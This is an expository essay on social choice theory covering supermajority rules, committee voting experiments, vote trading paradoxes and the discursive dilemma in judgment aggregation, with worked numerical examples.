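A group that doesn't want veto players can still make cycles harder by requiring more votes for a change. Suppose a change needs *q* votes out of *n*. A cycle among *m* options consists of *m* winning votes, each with at most *n* − *q* members who don't support it. Nobody with a consistent ranking supports all *m* changes, because that would mean preferring A to B, B to C and so on back to A. Every member must therefore be among the non-supporters at least once, so a cycle is possible only if *m* is at least *n*/(*n* − *q*).

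When a motion needs 67 votes out of 100, *n*/(*n* − *q*) is 100/33, or about 3.03, so three options cannot cycle, but four can. For example, if four blocs of 25 members have rotated rankings, each option beats the next by 75 to 25, and the last beats the first by the same margin.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Most options that can never cycle |
|---|---|
| 51 | 2 |
| 67 | 3 |
| 76 | 4 |
| 91 | 11 |
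| 99 | 99 |
| 100 | No limit |

A club of 100 choosing among several hundred possible fleets of aircraft would need unanimity to be certain of avoiding a cycle.

Budgets can take so many values that the formula is almost useless for them, but in 1979 Joseph Greenberg proved a version that counts policy dimensions instead of options. He assumed that the possible plans are bounded, that preferences change smoothly, and that a member who likes two plans at least as much as a third also likes any mixture of the two at least as much as the third. With *d* dimensions, there is then always a plan that no other can beat, provided the required share of the vote is more than *d*/(*d* + 1). The share must exceed one-half for one dimension, two-thirds for two and three-quarters for three. Requiring 67 votes out of 100 is therefore just enough for a decision about a roof and an archive, but not for one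 that also includes a car park. The three-member library committee requires exactly two-thirds of the vote, so it just misses the guarantee for two dimensions.

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that a smaller supermajority may be enough for a large electorate. They assumed that voters prefer whichever plan is nearer to their ideal, and that the distribution of these ideals is concave, meaning that the density of voters midway between any two points where there are voters is at least the average of the densities at those points. In any number of dimensions, a straight cut through the average ideal then leaves at most about 63.2% of voters on one side. Voters who prefer another plan to the average ideal all lie on that plan's side of such a cut, so no plan can beat the average ideal under a 64% rule.

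The theorem's weak point is its assumption about how opinion is distributed, which rules out separate camps. If an electorate has three equal camps at the corners of a triangle, any two have two-thirds of the votes, and some pair can always find a change that both prefer. The theorem is also of little use for a board of nine, because nine people's opinions don't form a smooth distribution.

### Deciding one subject at a time

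Kenneth Shepsle gave a different answer in 1979 and developed it with Barry Weingast in 1981. Legislatures send different subjects to different committees, and often forbid amendments that bring in another subject. This splits a decision with many dimensions into a series of one-dimensional decisions, each of which has a median.

The library committee sets one budget for the roof and one for the archive. In thousands of pounds, with the roof first, the members' ideals are (20, 20), (60, 20) and (20, 60). In an open vote, members 2 and 3 would replace (20, 20) with (30, 30). But if each motion may change only one budget, only member 2 votes to spend more on the roof, and only member 3 votes to spend more on the archive. Both motions fail, so the committee stays at (20, 20) and never votes on (30, 30).

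Shepsle called this a structure-induced equilibrium, because the plan is stable under the committee's procedure but wouldn't be under majority rule alone. Members 2 and 3 could still undo it by promising to vote for each other's increase, so the plan's stability also depends on how far they trust each other.

Many committees can also refuse to let a proposal reach the full body. *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey, 2005) describes a test in which Roger Kormendi and Plott gave one member of a five-person committee the power to block proposals. Only one plan was stable without that power, but adding it should make every plan on the line between that one and the blocker's ideal stable, since the blocker won't allow a move further from their ideal. The committees' choices closely matched this prediction.

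A second chamber can have a similar effect. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues (2017), in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*, argue that requiring a majority in both chambers makes a stable plan more likely, even when a single chamber would have no stable plan. Suppose everyone in one chamber wants to cut both budgets and everyone in the other wants to raise both. Only changes that raise one budget and cut the other can pass, so the choice becomes close to one-dimensional.

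### Fighting over the rules

In 1980 William Riker objected that this only moves the instability from the choice of policies to the choice of procedures. Members choose their procedures, usually by majority vote, and they can see which policies a procedure favours. Members 2 and 3 of the library committee prefer (30, 30) to (20, 20), so they have a reason to repeal the rule that prevents a vote on (30, 30). If the committee's preferences among policies cycle, its preferences among the rules that produce those policies should cycle too.

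One answer is that rules are often harder to change than policies. The US House of Representatives, for instance, needs a two-thirds vote to suspend its rules. This requirement protects a procedure once it exists, but it doesn't explain why a majority agreed to that protection.

A better answer is that a rule applies to many future decisions, most of which members can't foresee. Member 2 gains from an open vote this year, but next year members 1 and 3 might use one to cut the roof budget. A member who can't tell which side of the next dispute she will be on has less reason to fight about procedure, and keeping the old rule spares her from negotiating a new one each time. This explanation works less well when members know whom a rule favours, as those in a permanent minority usually do.

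From 1996, Israeli voters cast one ballot for prime minister and another for a party. Supporters hoped this would strengthen the prime minister and the larger, more moderate parties. Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, used surveys to place voters and parties on two dimensions, security and religion. Before the reform, the Labor Party's position was the Condorcet winner in parliament. Afterwards, small parties did better and parliament no longer had a Condorcet winner, although voters' opinions had barely moved. Within a few years, a large majority in parliament voted to restore the old system.

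That is roughly what Riker predicted, except that the politicians made a change, disliked it and went back, rather than cycling. It is a single case, and other things in Israeli politics changed in the same years. Experiments add little evidence. Hoffer and Niederjohn found only one earlier study that let groups choose their own voting rule, and the only options were simple majority and unanimity.

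### What laboratory committees choose

Riker's worry matters less if majority rule produces fairly predictable results without special procedures. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, compared 16 theories about what a committee will choose. As Palfrey describes the experiment, they ran 65 committees of five. The options were unlabeled points on a blackboard, and each member's pay depended on where the final choice lay. Every committee began at a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could propose another point, and the committee moved there if a majority voted for it. This continued until a majority voted to adjourn.

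In Fiorina and Plott's experiments, some committees had a stable point that could beat every other point. Few committees chose it exactly, but most ended up nearby, and the theory that they would choose it predicted their decisions better than any other theory. In other committees, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal point slightly, just enough to remove the stable point. The outcomes still clustered in one area, much as before, although they should have scattered widely if anything can happen without a stable point.

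Fiorina and Plott had no theory that explained this, and they wondered whether an undiscovered one might. The results also differed considerably when less money was at stake. Palfrey reports that low pay mainly made the outcomes more scattered, which is a reason for caution about committees whose members don't much care what happens.

In 1980 Nicholas Miller proposed the uncovered set, the same set that limits what an agenda setter can get from voters who look ahead. At first nobody could calculate it for most committees. By about 2000 an ordinary computer could check every point on a fine grid, and Bianco and colleagues used this to estimate the set and test it against experiments. In the Fiorina–Plott committees without a stable point, they found 12 of the 15 outcomes inside the uncovered set and another very close to its edge. Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee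 Decision Making*, report that 90% of outcomes fell inside the set across nearly a dozen such experiments.

The researchers explained those older results after the fact. In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008) ran new experiments, shifting some members' ideal points to move the uncovered set. The five-member committees could exchange anonymous messages, while the larger ones could communicate little or not at all.

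| Committees | Sessions | Outcomes in the uncovered set | Outcomes in it or one grid step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Five members, small uncovered set | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the uncovered set took up 64% of the area in which no change could please everyone. Even a random choice from that area would usually have fallen inside the set. The second row is stronger evidence, because the set took up only 18% of the area. Random choices would have fallen inside it about five times, but 17 outcomes did. The outcomes also moved when the set did. However, more than half of the 35-member committees chose a point outside the set, and the points inside aren't necessarily stable, since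 a majority may still prefer to move from one to another.

Grofman and Godfrey describe an alternative to the uncovered set theory, in which groups settle near the "strong point", the option that loses to the fewest others. It accounts for the older results equally well. Bianco and colleagues tested the two theories by dividing the area around the strong point into quarters, and found that more outcomes fell in the quarters containing more of the uncovered set. Grofman and Godfrey object that neither theory describes the steps by which members, choosing among countless possible proposals, arrive at such outcomes.

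Fairness may be part of the explanation, because central plans tend to give everyone something. In an experiment by Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller where the stable option and the fair option were different, eight of ten committees chose the fair one. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, reused two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements and had each committee decide repeatedly with the same preferences. The choices drifted away from the stable point over time, and committees without a stable point behaved no differently. Real committees also meet repeatedly, so most of these experiments, which used single meetings, may overstate the stable point's influence.

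Evidence from the US Senate fits the uncovered set better than majority-party control. In 1974 the Democratic leadership introduced an education bill that was liberal on both school funding and racial integration. A series of amendments made it more conservative on race. Bianco and colleagues estimate that the final version lay inside the uncovered set for the whole Senate but outside the one for the Democrats alone. In two other Senate debates, they report the same pattern of bills moving into the set and staying there. These results all depend on estimates of where the senators and the bills stood.

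### What stability costs

Vetoes and large majorities keep policies in place whether or not they are any good. Suppose five councillors' favourite library budgets are £20,000, £30,000, £50,000, £60,000 and £90,000. Under simple majority rule, only £50,000 can't be outvoted. If a change needs four votes, any existing budget from £30,000 to £60,000 survives, and if it needs all five, any from £20,000 to £90,000 does. With an existing budget of £35,000 and a four-vote rule, three of the five want to spend more and can't. Under the same rule, the same councillors with the same opinions would keep either £30,000 or £60,000 if they inherited it, so the rule avoids cycles by making the outcome depend on past decisions.

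Critics often complain that supermajority rules give each member of a blocking minority more weight than each member of the majority. The Italian jurist Bruno Leoni replies, in an extract in Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, that majority rule isn't equal either, because it gives 51 voters the whole decision and the other 49 nothing. That is true of any single vote, but under majority rule either side can win by gaining a few supporters, whereas a supermajority rule always favours whoever prefers the default.

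A group might get stability with less sacrifice if its members didn't bother with small improvements. Feld and Grofman, in *Stability induced by no quibbling*, study a norm against proposing minor changes. Grofman and Godfrey discuss a related idea, in which members give the current plan the benefit of the doubt and vote against it only for a large enough gain. In the library committee, no plan brings two members each more than about £3,340 closer to their ideals than (30, 30) does. If nobody votes for a change worth less than £3,400 to them, no other plan can defeat (30, 30), and the members give up very little to keep it.

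Larger costs of change can do harm, though. Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson charged every member of a laboratory committee a fee whenever a proposal passed. In theory, even a small fee creates a stable point where there was none. But Palfrey reports that in committees that already had a stable point, the fee made outcomes more scattered. Some members seem to have voted against changes that would have helped them because they feared paying for further changes later, and a few committees never left the starting point, where everyone earned little.

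## Vote trading that leaves every member worse off

Two members of the library committee could get around the rule against changing both budgets in one motion by promising to vote for each other's increase. This is a vote trade, or logroll, in which each member votes against their own view on one matter to win on another. Both traders gain, but if every pair in a committee trades, all the members can end up worse off than if nobody had traded.

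Suppose a county council has three members, each from a different town and each sponsoring two local projects. Each project would bring its sponsor's town a net gain of £3 million and cost each of the other two towns £2 million. The members care only about their own towns, and the council votes on the six projects separately. If everyone votes sincerely, each project fails by two votes to one, and no town gains or loses.

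Now members 1 and 2 agree that each will vote for one of the other's projects, so both projects pass. Each of their towns gains £3 million from one project and loses £2 million on the other, while member 3's town loses £4 million. The other pairs then make similar deals over the remaining projects. The table gives each town's position in millions of pounds.

| After | Projects passed | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
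|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 trade | 2 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 2 and 3 trade | 4 | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| 1 and 3 trade | 6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Before the last trade, members 1 and 3 can see that the trading has gone badly for them, but refusing to trade would leave each at −£3 million instead of −£2 million. A trade always adds £1 million for each partner, whatever the other pairs do, and the loss falls on the member left out. All three members would sign an agreement to reject every project, but any two would then gain by breaking it together.

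A committee whose preferences cycle fails the test of transitivity, but Buchanan could question why a group should have to pass that test. The council fails a much weaker test, because it ends up with six projects when every member would prefer none. This test compares only two outcomes and doesn't require the council to have goals of its own. The council also reaches this result without an outside trader or a scheming chair.

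Riker and Brams were the first to make this argument with a worked example, in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). As Casella and Macé retell it in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020), three members again face six bills, but without trading all six would pass, for a total gain of 2 to each member. Each pair then trades votes to defeat two bills. Each trader gains 2 by giving up a bill worth 2 to them and blocking one worth −4, while the third member loses 6. After three trades no bill passes, and everyone has 0 instead of 2.

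Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably good for society but that systematic trading was dangerous. Their example gives little support for this distinction, because even in the first trade the third member loses more than the two traders together gain.

### The link between trading and cycles

Tullock claimed that majority cycles would vanish if vote trading were normal. But in the county council, the members' preferences already contain a cycle, and that cycle makes trading possible. Just two projects, one of member 1's and one of member 2's, are enough to show this.

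| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pass | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Only member 2's passes | −2 | 3 | −2 |

Members 1 and 2 prefer both projects to neither. Members 2 and 3 prefer member 2's project alone to both. Members 1 and 3 prefer neither project to member 2's alone.

The same thing happens whenever preferences are separable, meaning that a member's view of one bill doesn't depend on which other bills pass. R. E. Park showed in 1967 that if one package of decisions beats all the others, it must be the package the group would reach without trading. Any other package decides at least one bill against the majority's wishes, so a majority would prefer the same package with that bill reversed. If a majority also prefers some package to the no-trade one, then every package loses to another. Because the number of packages is finite, moving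 repeatedly from a package to one that beats it must eventually lead back to an earlier package, which makes a cycle.

In a committee of three, any two traders form a majority, so every profitable trade implies a cycle. Peter Bernholz, Thomas Schwartz and several others reached versions of this result independently in the 1970s. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, went further and claimed that the conditions for trading and for cycles are logically equivalent.

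Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, showed that this is too strong for larger groups, because two traders can gain while a majority loses. In one of his examples, five members vote on two bills, A and B, and each bill would fail by three votes to two. Their views are as follows:

- Member 1 strongly wants B and mildly opposes A.
- Member 2 strongly wants A and mildly opposes B.
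- Member 3 wants B but opposes A more strongly.
- Member 4 wants A but opposes B more strongly.
- Member 5 opposes both.

Members 1 and 2 trade votes and both bills pass, which leaves the other three members worse off. There is no cycle here, and rejecting both bills is the Condorcet winner. Miller also found cases with a cycle but no profitable trade between two members, because three members must act together to change the result. So trading and cycles go together only when a majority gains from the trade.

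### When trading makes a group better off

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock defended vote trading because an ordinary majority vote gives a nearly indifferent member the same weight as one with a great deal at stake. Trading lets members give up influence over minor matters in return for influence over matters they care about, so a minority with strong views can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

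Whether this helps the council depends on how much the projects are worth. In the next table, each project still costs every other town £2 million, and only its value to its sponsor varies. All figures are in millions of pounds.

| Value to sponsor | Each trader's gain from one trade | Effect of one trade on all three towns together | Each member's position after all three trades |
|---|---|---|---|
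| 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Members will trade votes whenever a project is worth more than £2 million to its sponsor, but trading benefits the towns as a whole only when the project is worth more than £4 million. Between those figures, members still trade because they ignore the cost to the third town, which is larger than their own combined gain.

A larger council has the same problem. Suppose five of nine members agree to pass one project each, and every project still costs each of the other towns £2 million. The five gain if their projects are worth more than £8 million each, because each of them pays for four other projects. But each project costs the other eight towns £16 million, and the five members count only the half that falls on their own towns.

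Buchanan and Tullock's case for vote trading is strong when the projects are valuable enough. If each is worth £5 million, members who vote sincerely reject all six, although every member would be £2 million better off if all six passed. With trading banned, the council would then fail the same test that it fails with trading allowed when each project is worth £3 million.

Members could also trade votes for money. In an example that Casella and Macé discuss, a proposal is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex but costs Bob 30. It would pass two to one, although Bob loses more than the others gain. If Bob paid each of them 13 to vote against it, all three would be better off than if it passed. But Bob needs only one more vote, so he would rather pay one of them and leave the other with nothing.

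The effect of selling votes depends on who arranges the sales. In experiments by Casella, Palfrey and Turban, groups did better than with no trade when the two sides' leaders arranged them. In an anonymous market, the minority won too often, and trading could leave the group worse off overall. Casella and Macé see more promise in giving each member a stock of votes to spread over several decisions, so members can show what they care about without making deals.

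### Where the trading stops

Each trade changes who can decide the remaining votes, which may allow new trades, so it isn't obvious that trading ever ends. Casella and Palfrey (2018) studied this in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*. They treat votes as paper ballots, each marked for a particular bill, that members can exchange repeatedly. They assume that preferences are separable and that any set of members can make a trade that would benefit all of them if the council voted immediately afterwards.

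Casella and Palfrey proved that there is always a sequence of trades that leads to a stable position, in which nobody has a profitable trade left. If every available trade has some chance of happening next, trading ends with probability one.

When two members swap one vote each, both give up a vote on a bill that matters less to them for a vote on one that matters more. A member's score is the sum of how much each vote they hold matters to them, so every such swap raises both members' scores. In the council with £3 million projects, each member starts with 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14, and each trade replaces a vote worth 2 with one worth 3. The number of votes is limited, so scores can't rise forever and the swaps must eventually stop. More complicated trades can lower a member's score, which is why some sequences of trades return to an earlier allocation of votes and repeat.

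If only pairs can trade, and they exchange no more votes than they need to, every sequence of trades ends. But it can end with everyone worse off, as it did in the council. If all the members can also trade together, they would leave any outcome when they all preferred another. The three council members, at −2 each, would return one another's ballots and go back to 0. The pairs could then start trading again, and the whole process could repeat.

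Suppose instead that members 1 and 2 trade twice, so that each gets both of their own projects. Each is then £2 million better off, and member 3 loses £8 million. Neither of them still needs a vote from member 3, so the trading ends there. Any other outcome would be worse for member 1 or member 2, so the council passes the test of unanimity, even though the three towns together lose £4 million.

Trading can also miss a Condorcet winner. With only two bills, it always eventually reaches the winner if there is one. In Miller's example, members 3 and 4 can reverse the first trade with one of their own. But Casella and Palfrey give an example with five members and three bills where trading stops with only one bill passed, even though passing all three is the Condorcet winner. Three members would prefer to pass all three, but another member has collected three of the five votes on one of the rejected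 bills and can block it alone. Tullock was right that trading can stop, but a majority may still prefer a different outcome when it does.

*Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment that let pairs of members trade votes in committees of five facing two or three issues. The experiment used three sets of preferences, and with each set at least two-thirds of the final vote allocations were stable. Wherever the theory predicted that members with given preferences would gain or lose votes on an issue, they did so on average.

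The theory predicted individual trades less well. Many trades changed no result, because participants were collecting extra votes on issues they cared about. Casella and Palfrey suggest that they did this as a precaution against later trades. Participants didn't seem to work out the whole sequence of trades in advance, and the data clearly rejected a model in which they did.

### Keeping the promise

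Real members usually can't hand over their ballots, so a trade depends on trust. If the council votes on member 1's project before member 2's, member 1 can accept member 2's support and then vote against member 2's project. Members who expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to keep their word, because a cheated partner can retaliate. Casella and Macé describe experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy in which people voted on one another's proposals in turn without binding agreements. Cooperation was only partial, and proposals passed more often if they came early in the sequence.

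Putting several projects into one bill removes the need for trust, since the projects all pass or fail together. It also gives power to whoever writes the bill, who can use popular local projects to get an unpopular one passed. Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia showed that a chair who wants to pass as much as possible can recreate the council's problem without any promises between members.

Suppose there are only three projects, one for each town, again worth £3 million to the sponsor's town and costing each of the others £2 million. A bill containing all three would cost every town £1 million, so all members would reject it. The chair divides each project in half and writes three bills, each combining half of one town's project with half of another's. Each bill gives two towns a net gain of £0.5 million each and costs the third £2 million, so each passes by two votes to one. All three projects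 go ahead, and every town loses £1 million.

### Evidence from legislatures

Legislators have good reasons to hide their trades, especially from constituents whose interests they voted against. In the US Congress, committees can also settle a trade while drafting a bill, so it never appears in the voting record. Researchers therefore have to infer trading from indirect evidence.

Thomas Stratmann looked for cases in which members of Congress voted against their constituents' interests, including on farm bills. His statistical analysis attributed a substantial fraction of these votes to trading. The result depends on how well he could measure what constituents wanted and rule out other explanations, such as pressure from party leaders. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, instead looked for networks of legislators who repaid one another's support. *Unlocking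 Democratic Efficiency* (2023) cites work by Rui Esteves and Gabriel Geisler Mesevage suggesting that MPs traded votes to advance their individual interests.

This is evidence that legislators trade votes, but not that trading leaves all of them worse off. To find a real case like the county council's, a researcher would have to know what each bill was worth to each member and which bills would have passed without trading. A voting record contains neither, and a member who traded has little reason to reveal this information.

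## Consistent members, inconsistent group judgments: the discursive dilemma

Perhaps unsurprisingly, the county councillors' deals left them with projects nobody wanted, since they wanted different things. But the combined findings of judges on a court can contradict one another even though the judges all have the same job of finding out what happened and applying the law.

Suppose three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. All three judges accept this rule and apply it correctly to their own findings.

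| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The judges find by majority vote that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because different pairs of judges form the majorities on contract and breach, and only Judge 1 belongs to both.

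A group can even endorse every premise of a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a worker-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The workers agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. If there are three workers and each doubts a different condition, every condition passes two to one, although all three oppose the purchase.

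### From courts to other groups

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories about appeal courts neither explained nor took account of the fact that these courts decide as groups. They later used the contract case to show that a court could rule either way on the same findings, depending on which votes it counted. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox. In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that it affects any group that reasons its way to a decision, and renamed it the discursive dilemma.

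Many groups have to reason in this way, such as a promotions committee applying criteria or a charity's trustees following instructions. The votes can take place at different meetings. In List and Pettit's example, a political party decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it votes not to, its three decisions may be inconsistent, even if each member's own budget is consistent.

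A commenter on the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* objects that there is no single majority, since a different set of people wins each vote. This is close to Buchanan's objection to Arrow. No judge has reasoned badly, but the court has to give the parties one ruling. If it finds a contract and a breach and then dismisses the claim, the plaintiff can fairly complain that the ruling doesn't follow from the findings. The post also gives Pettit's example of political movements, whose members may leave if the movement's positions don't fit together.

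### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit asked whether some rule other than majority voting would avoid the problem. They assumed that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and closed under implication, and asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- All judgments admitted: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Members treated alike: the result stays the same if members swap views with one another.
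- Propositions treated alike: if exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither, and the same voting pattern always has the same effect.
- Completeness: for each proposition under consideration, the group accepts either the proposition or its denial.
- Consistency: the group never accepts both a proposition and its denial.
- Closure under implication: the group accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from others it has accepted.

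They proved that no rule meets all six conditions if the group has at least two members and considers two separate propositions along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim.

The court table contains most of the proof. Liability means there was both a contract and a breach ("both"), so the judges who reject liability accept "not both". Two judges accept "contract", two accept "breach" and two accept "not both". If the rule treats members alike and propositions alike, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because "contract" and "breach" together imply "both". If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both", which implies "contract", a proposition it has rejected.

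The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so switching to a two-thirds rule or unanimity won't help. We can extend it to any larger odd number of judges by adding pairs in which one judge finds both a contract and a breach and the other finds neither. Each pair adds one supporter to "contract", one to "breach" and one to "not both", so the three still have equal support. The argument is simpler for an even number of judges. If half accept "both" and half accept "not both", the court has to accept both of these contradictory propositions or neither.

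List and Pettit acknowledge that treating all propositions alike is a demanding condition. A court could drop it by answering yes to a question only if every judge does, and otherwise answering no. In the table, it would find no contract, no breach and no liability. This rule always gives consistent findings, because all the judges accept "both" exactly when they all accept "contract" and all accept "breach". But it lets one judge establish that there was no contract, while it takes all three to establish that there was one. Here the court would reject "contract" and "breach" although two of its three judges accept each.

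### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The discursive dilemma resembles a majority cycle, and Dietrich and List (2005) made the connection exact in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*. They treated a ranking as a set of yes-or-no judgments such as "A is better than B", and the requirements on a ranking, including transitivity, as rules of logic. Majorities on the library committee accept "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". Under these rules, the three judgments are inconsistent, just as "contract", "breach" and "not liable" are in the discursive dilemma.

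Arrow's conditions are weaker than List and Pettit's in two ways. He ruled out a dictator but didn't require the rule to treat all members alike. His independence condition also allows the group to use a different rule for each proposition. To reach an impossibility from these weaker conditions (along with respect for unanimity), Dietrich and List needed propositions with closer logical connections, like those in rankings.

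Because of these connections, a coalition that can win on one comparison can win on every other, as in Arrow's proof. The rule therefore has to treat all the propositions alike, and Dietrich and List show that only a dictatorship then satisfies the conditions. Their derivation covers rankings without ties and gives a slightly weaker result than Arrow's when ties are allowed.

The contract case lacks some of these connections, so the court could avoid inconsistency by requiring unanimity for a yes. The same approach doesn't work for rankings. Suppose a committee of two ranks A above B, B above C and A above C by default, and changes the order of a pair only if both members prefer the reverse. One member ranks the options C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A. They disagree about A and B and about B and C, so those defaults stand. But both prefer C to A, so the committee ranks A above B,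 B above C and C above A, which is a cycle.

### Repairing the court's findings

If the court votes on contract and breach and derives liability from the results, it finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. The same procedure would make the worker-owned company buy the guard, although every worker opposes buying it.

Alternatively, the court can vote only on liability. It then dismisses the claim but gives no reasons, so the plaintiff doesn't learn whether the contract was invalid or the defendant kept to it. Giving no reasons may be acceptable when a group only has to act. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives the example of legislators who agree to protect a natural habitat but disagree about why. An official reason might offend people who would otherwise support the policy.

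A more general method is to take the questions in order and vote on each one unless the earlier answers already settle it. In the court's case, any two answers settle the third.

| Questions the court votes on | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract and liability | Yes | No | No |
| Breach and liability | No | Yes | No |

List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, gets the same three outcomes from a panel of experts on air pollution. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014), in *The Condorcet set*, prove that the order of the questions affects the outcome whenever the majority's judgments are inconsistent. Whoever arranges the questions then has some of an agenda setter's power. Majority opinion can't settle which order is right, because each of the three rulings overrides exactly one majority.

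Nehring and colleagues also discuss a rule that doesn't depend on order. The group adopts whichever consistent set of judgments is nearest to its members' views, meaning the one with the fewest disagreements in total. For the court, the count is as follows:

| Possible ruling | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
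| No contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The result is a three-way tie, but on a larger court the rule can select a single ruling. If three of seven judges share Judge 1's views, two share Judge 2's and two share Judge 3's, the majorities for contract and breach are five to two, and the majority against liability is only four to three. Finding the defendant liable then produces 8 disagreements and the next best rulings produce 10, so the rule overrides the narrowest majority and keeps the other two.

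But the nearest set depends on which questions the court lists. Suppose the court of three adds "Does the defendant owe damages?", and the answer is yes exactly when the defendant is liable. A finding of liability now produces 6 disagreements, while the rulings in the table's second and third rows produce 5 each. The added question only repeats the question of liability, but it breaks the tie in the defendant's favour.

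### Judges who misreport their views

Voting on the premises also gives members a reason to lie. Judge 2 believes that there was a contract but no breach. If she cares mainly about the outcome, she can vote that there was no contract either. The court then finds by two votes to one that there was no contract and dismisses the claim, as she wanted. Judge 3 can get the same result by voting that there was no breach.

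List reports a result he proved with Franz Dietrich. Members who care mainly about the conclusion have an incentive to accept every premise if they accept the conclusion, and to reject every premise if they don't. If they all do this, voting on the premises always leads to the same decision as voting on the conclusion. In our case, Judges 2 and 3 would both deny the contract and the breach. The court would publish consistent reasons, but most of its judges would think each reason was false.

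Members who care mainly about getting the premises right have no reason to lie. List suggests that public discussion might encourage this attitude, but calls the idea speculation. Changing the procedure helps only to a limited extent. List and Dietrich proved that when members also vote on the rule linking premises to conclusion, no procedure can prevent manipulation while treating members alike, respecting unanimous judgments and always producing a complete and consistent result.

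### Preventing the contradiction

Sometimes the members' views make repairs unnecessary. Suppose an odd number of judges can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no. List and Pettit explain that the majority then agrees with the median judge on every question, so its judgments are as consistent as hers. Single-peaked preferences similarly keep majority rankings consistent. The three judges in the contract case can't line up this way because each is outvoted alone on one question, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

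A group can also prevent contradictions by requiring more votes. With *k* propositions, it must accept a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do. Fewer than one in *k* members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and that member's views are consistent. For contract, breach and liability, the share must exceed two-thirds. That means seven votes on a court of nine and unanimity on a court of three, and our three judges would reach no finding. The rule therefore suits a research panel, which can leave a question open, better than a court, which has to decide whether the defendant pays.

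### Which procedure gets the right answer?

If the questions have correct answers, a group might choose the procedure most likely to find them. List considers judges who are each right about each premise 65% of the time. If a defendant is liable, each judge has only a 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% chance of getting both premises right. A large panel that votes on liability will therefore almost always dismiss valid claims. If it votes on the premises instead, it will almost always reach the right answer, assuming the judges err independently.

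In other cases, a group does better by voting directly on the conclusion. List imagines a space agency's board deciding whether a shuttle is safe. If a component is faulty, most of the experts may realise that something is wrong but disagree about which component it is. A majority then clears each component, and a board that votes on the components declares the shuttle safe. If it had voted on the shuttle as a whole, it would have found the danger.

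Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, propose that judges discuss which procedure suits the case, considering for instance whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it, and then choose one by "metavote". The metavote has the weakness that Riker saw in votes about rules. Judges 2 and 3 may already know by then that voting directly on liability will get the claim dismissed, and be tempted to choose that procedure for that reason. A court could reduce the temptation by choosing procedures for whole classes of cases before the cases arrive.

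### How often it should happen

Suppose each of three judges is equally likely to answer yes or no to each premise. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of views, and six of them, or 9.4%, produce the contradiction in the court table. The comparable figure for a majority cycle with three voters and three options was 5.6%.

List reports that the probability of a contradiction approaches 25% as the group grows, against 8.77% for a cycle. In a very large group, only about a quarter of the members accept both premises, so the majority nearly always rejects the conclusion. Each premise has an even chance of passing, so both pass about a quarter of the time, and the group then contradicts itself by rejecting the conclusion. List also estimates that if every possible probability distribution of views is equally likely, contradictions occur 12.5% of the time and cycles less than 7% of the time.

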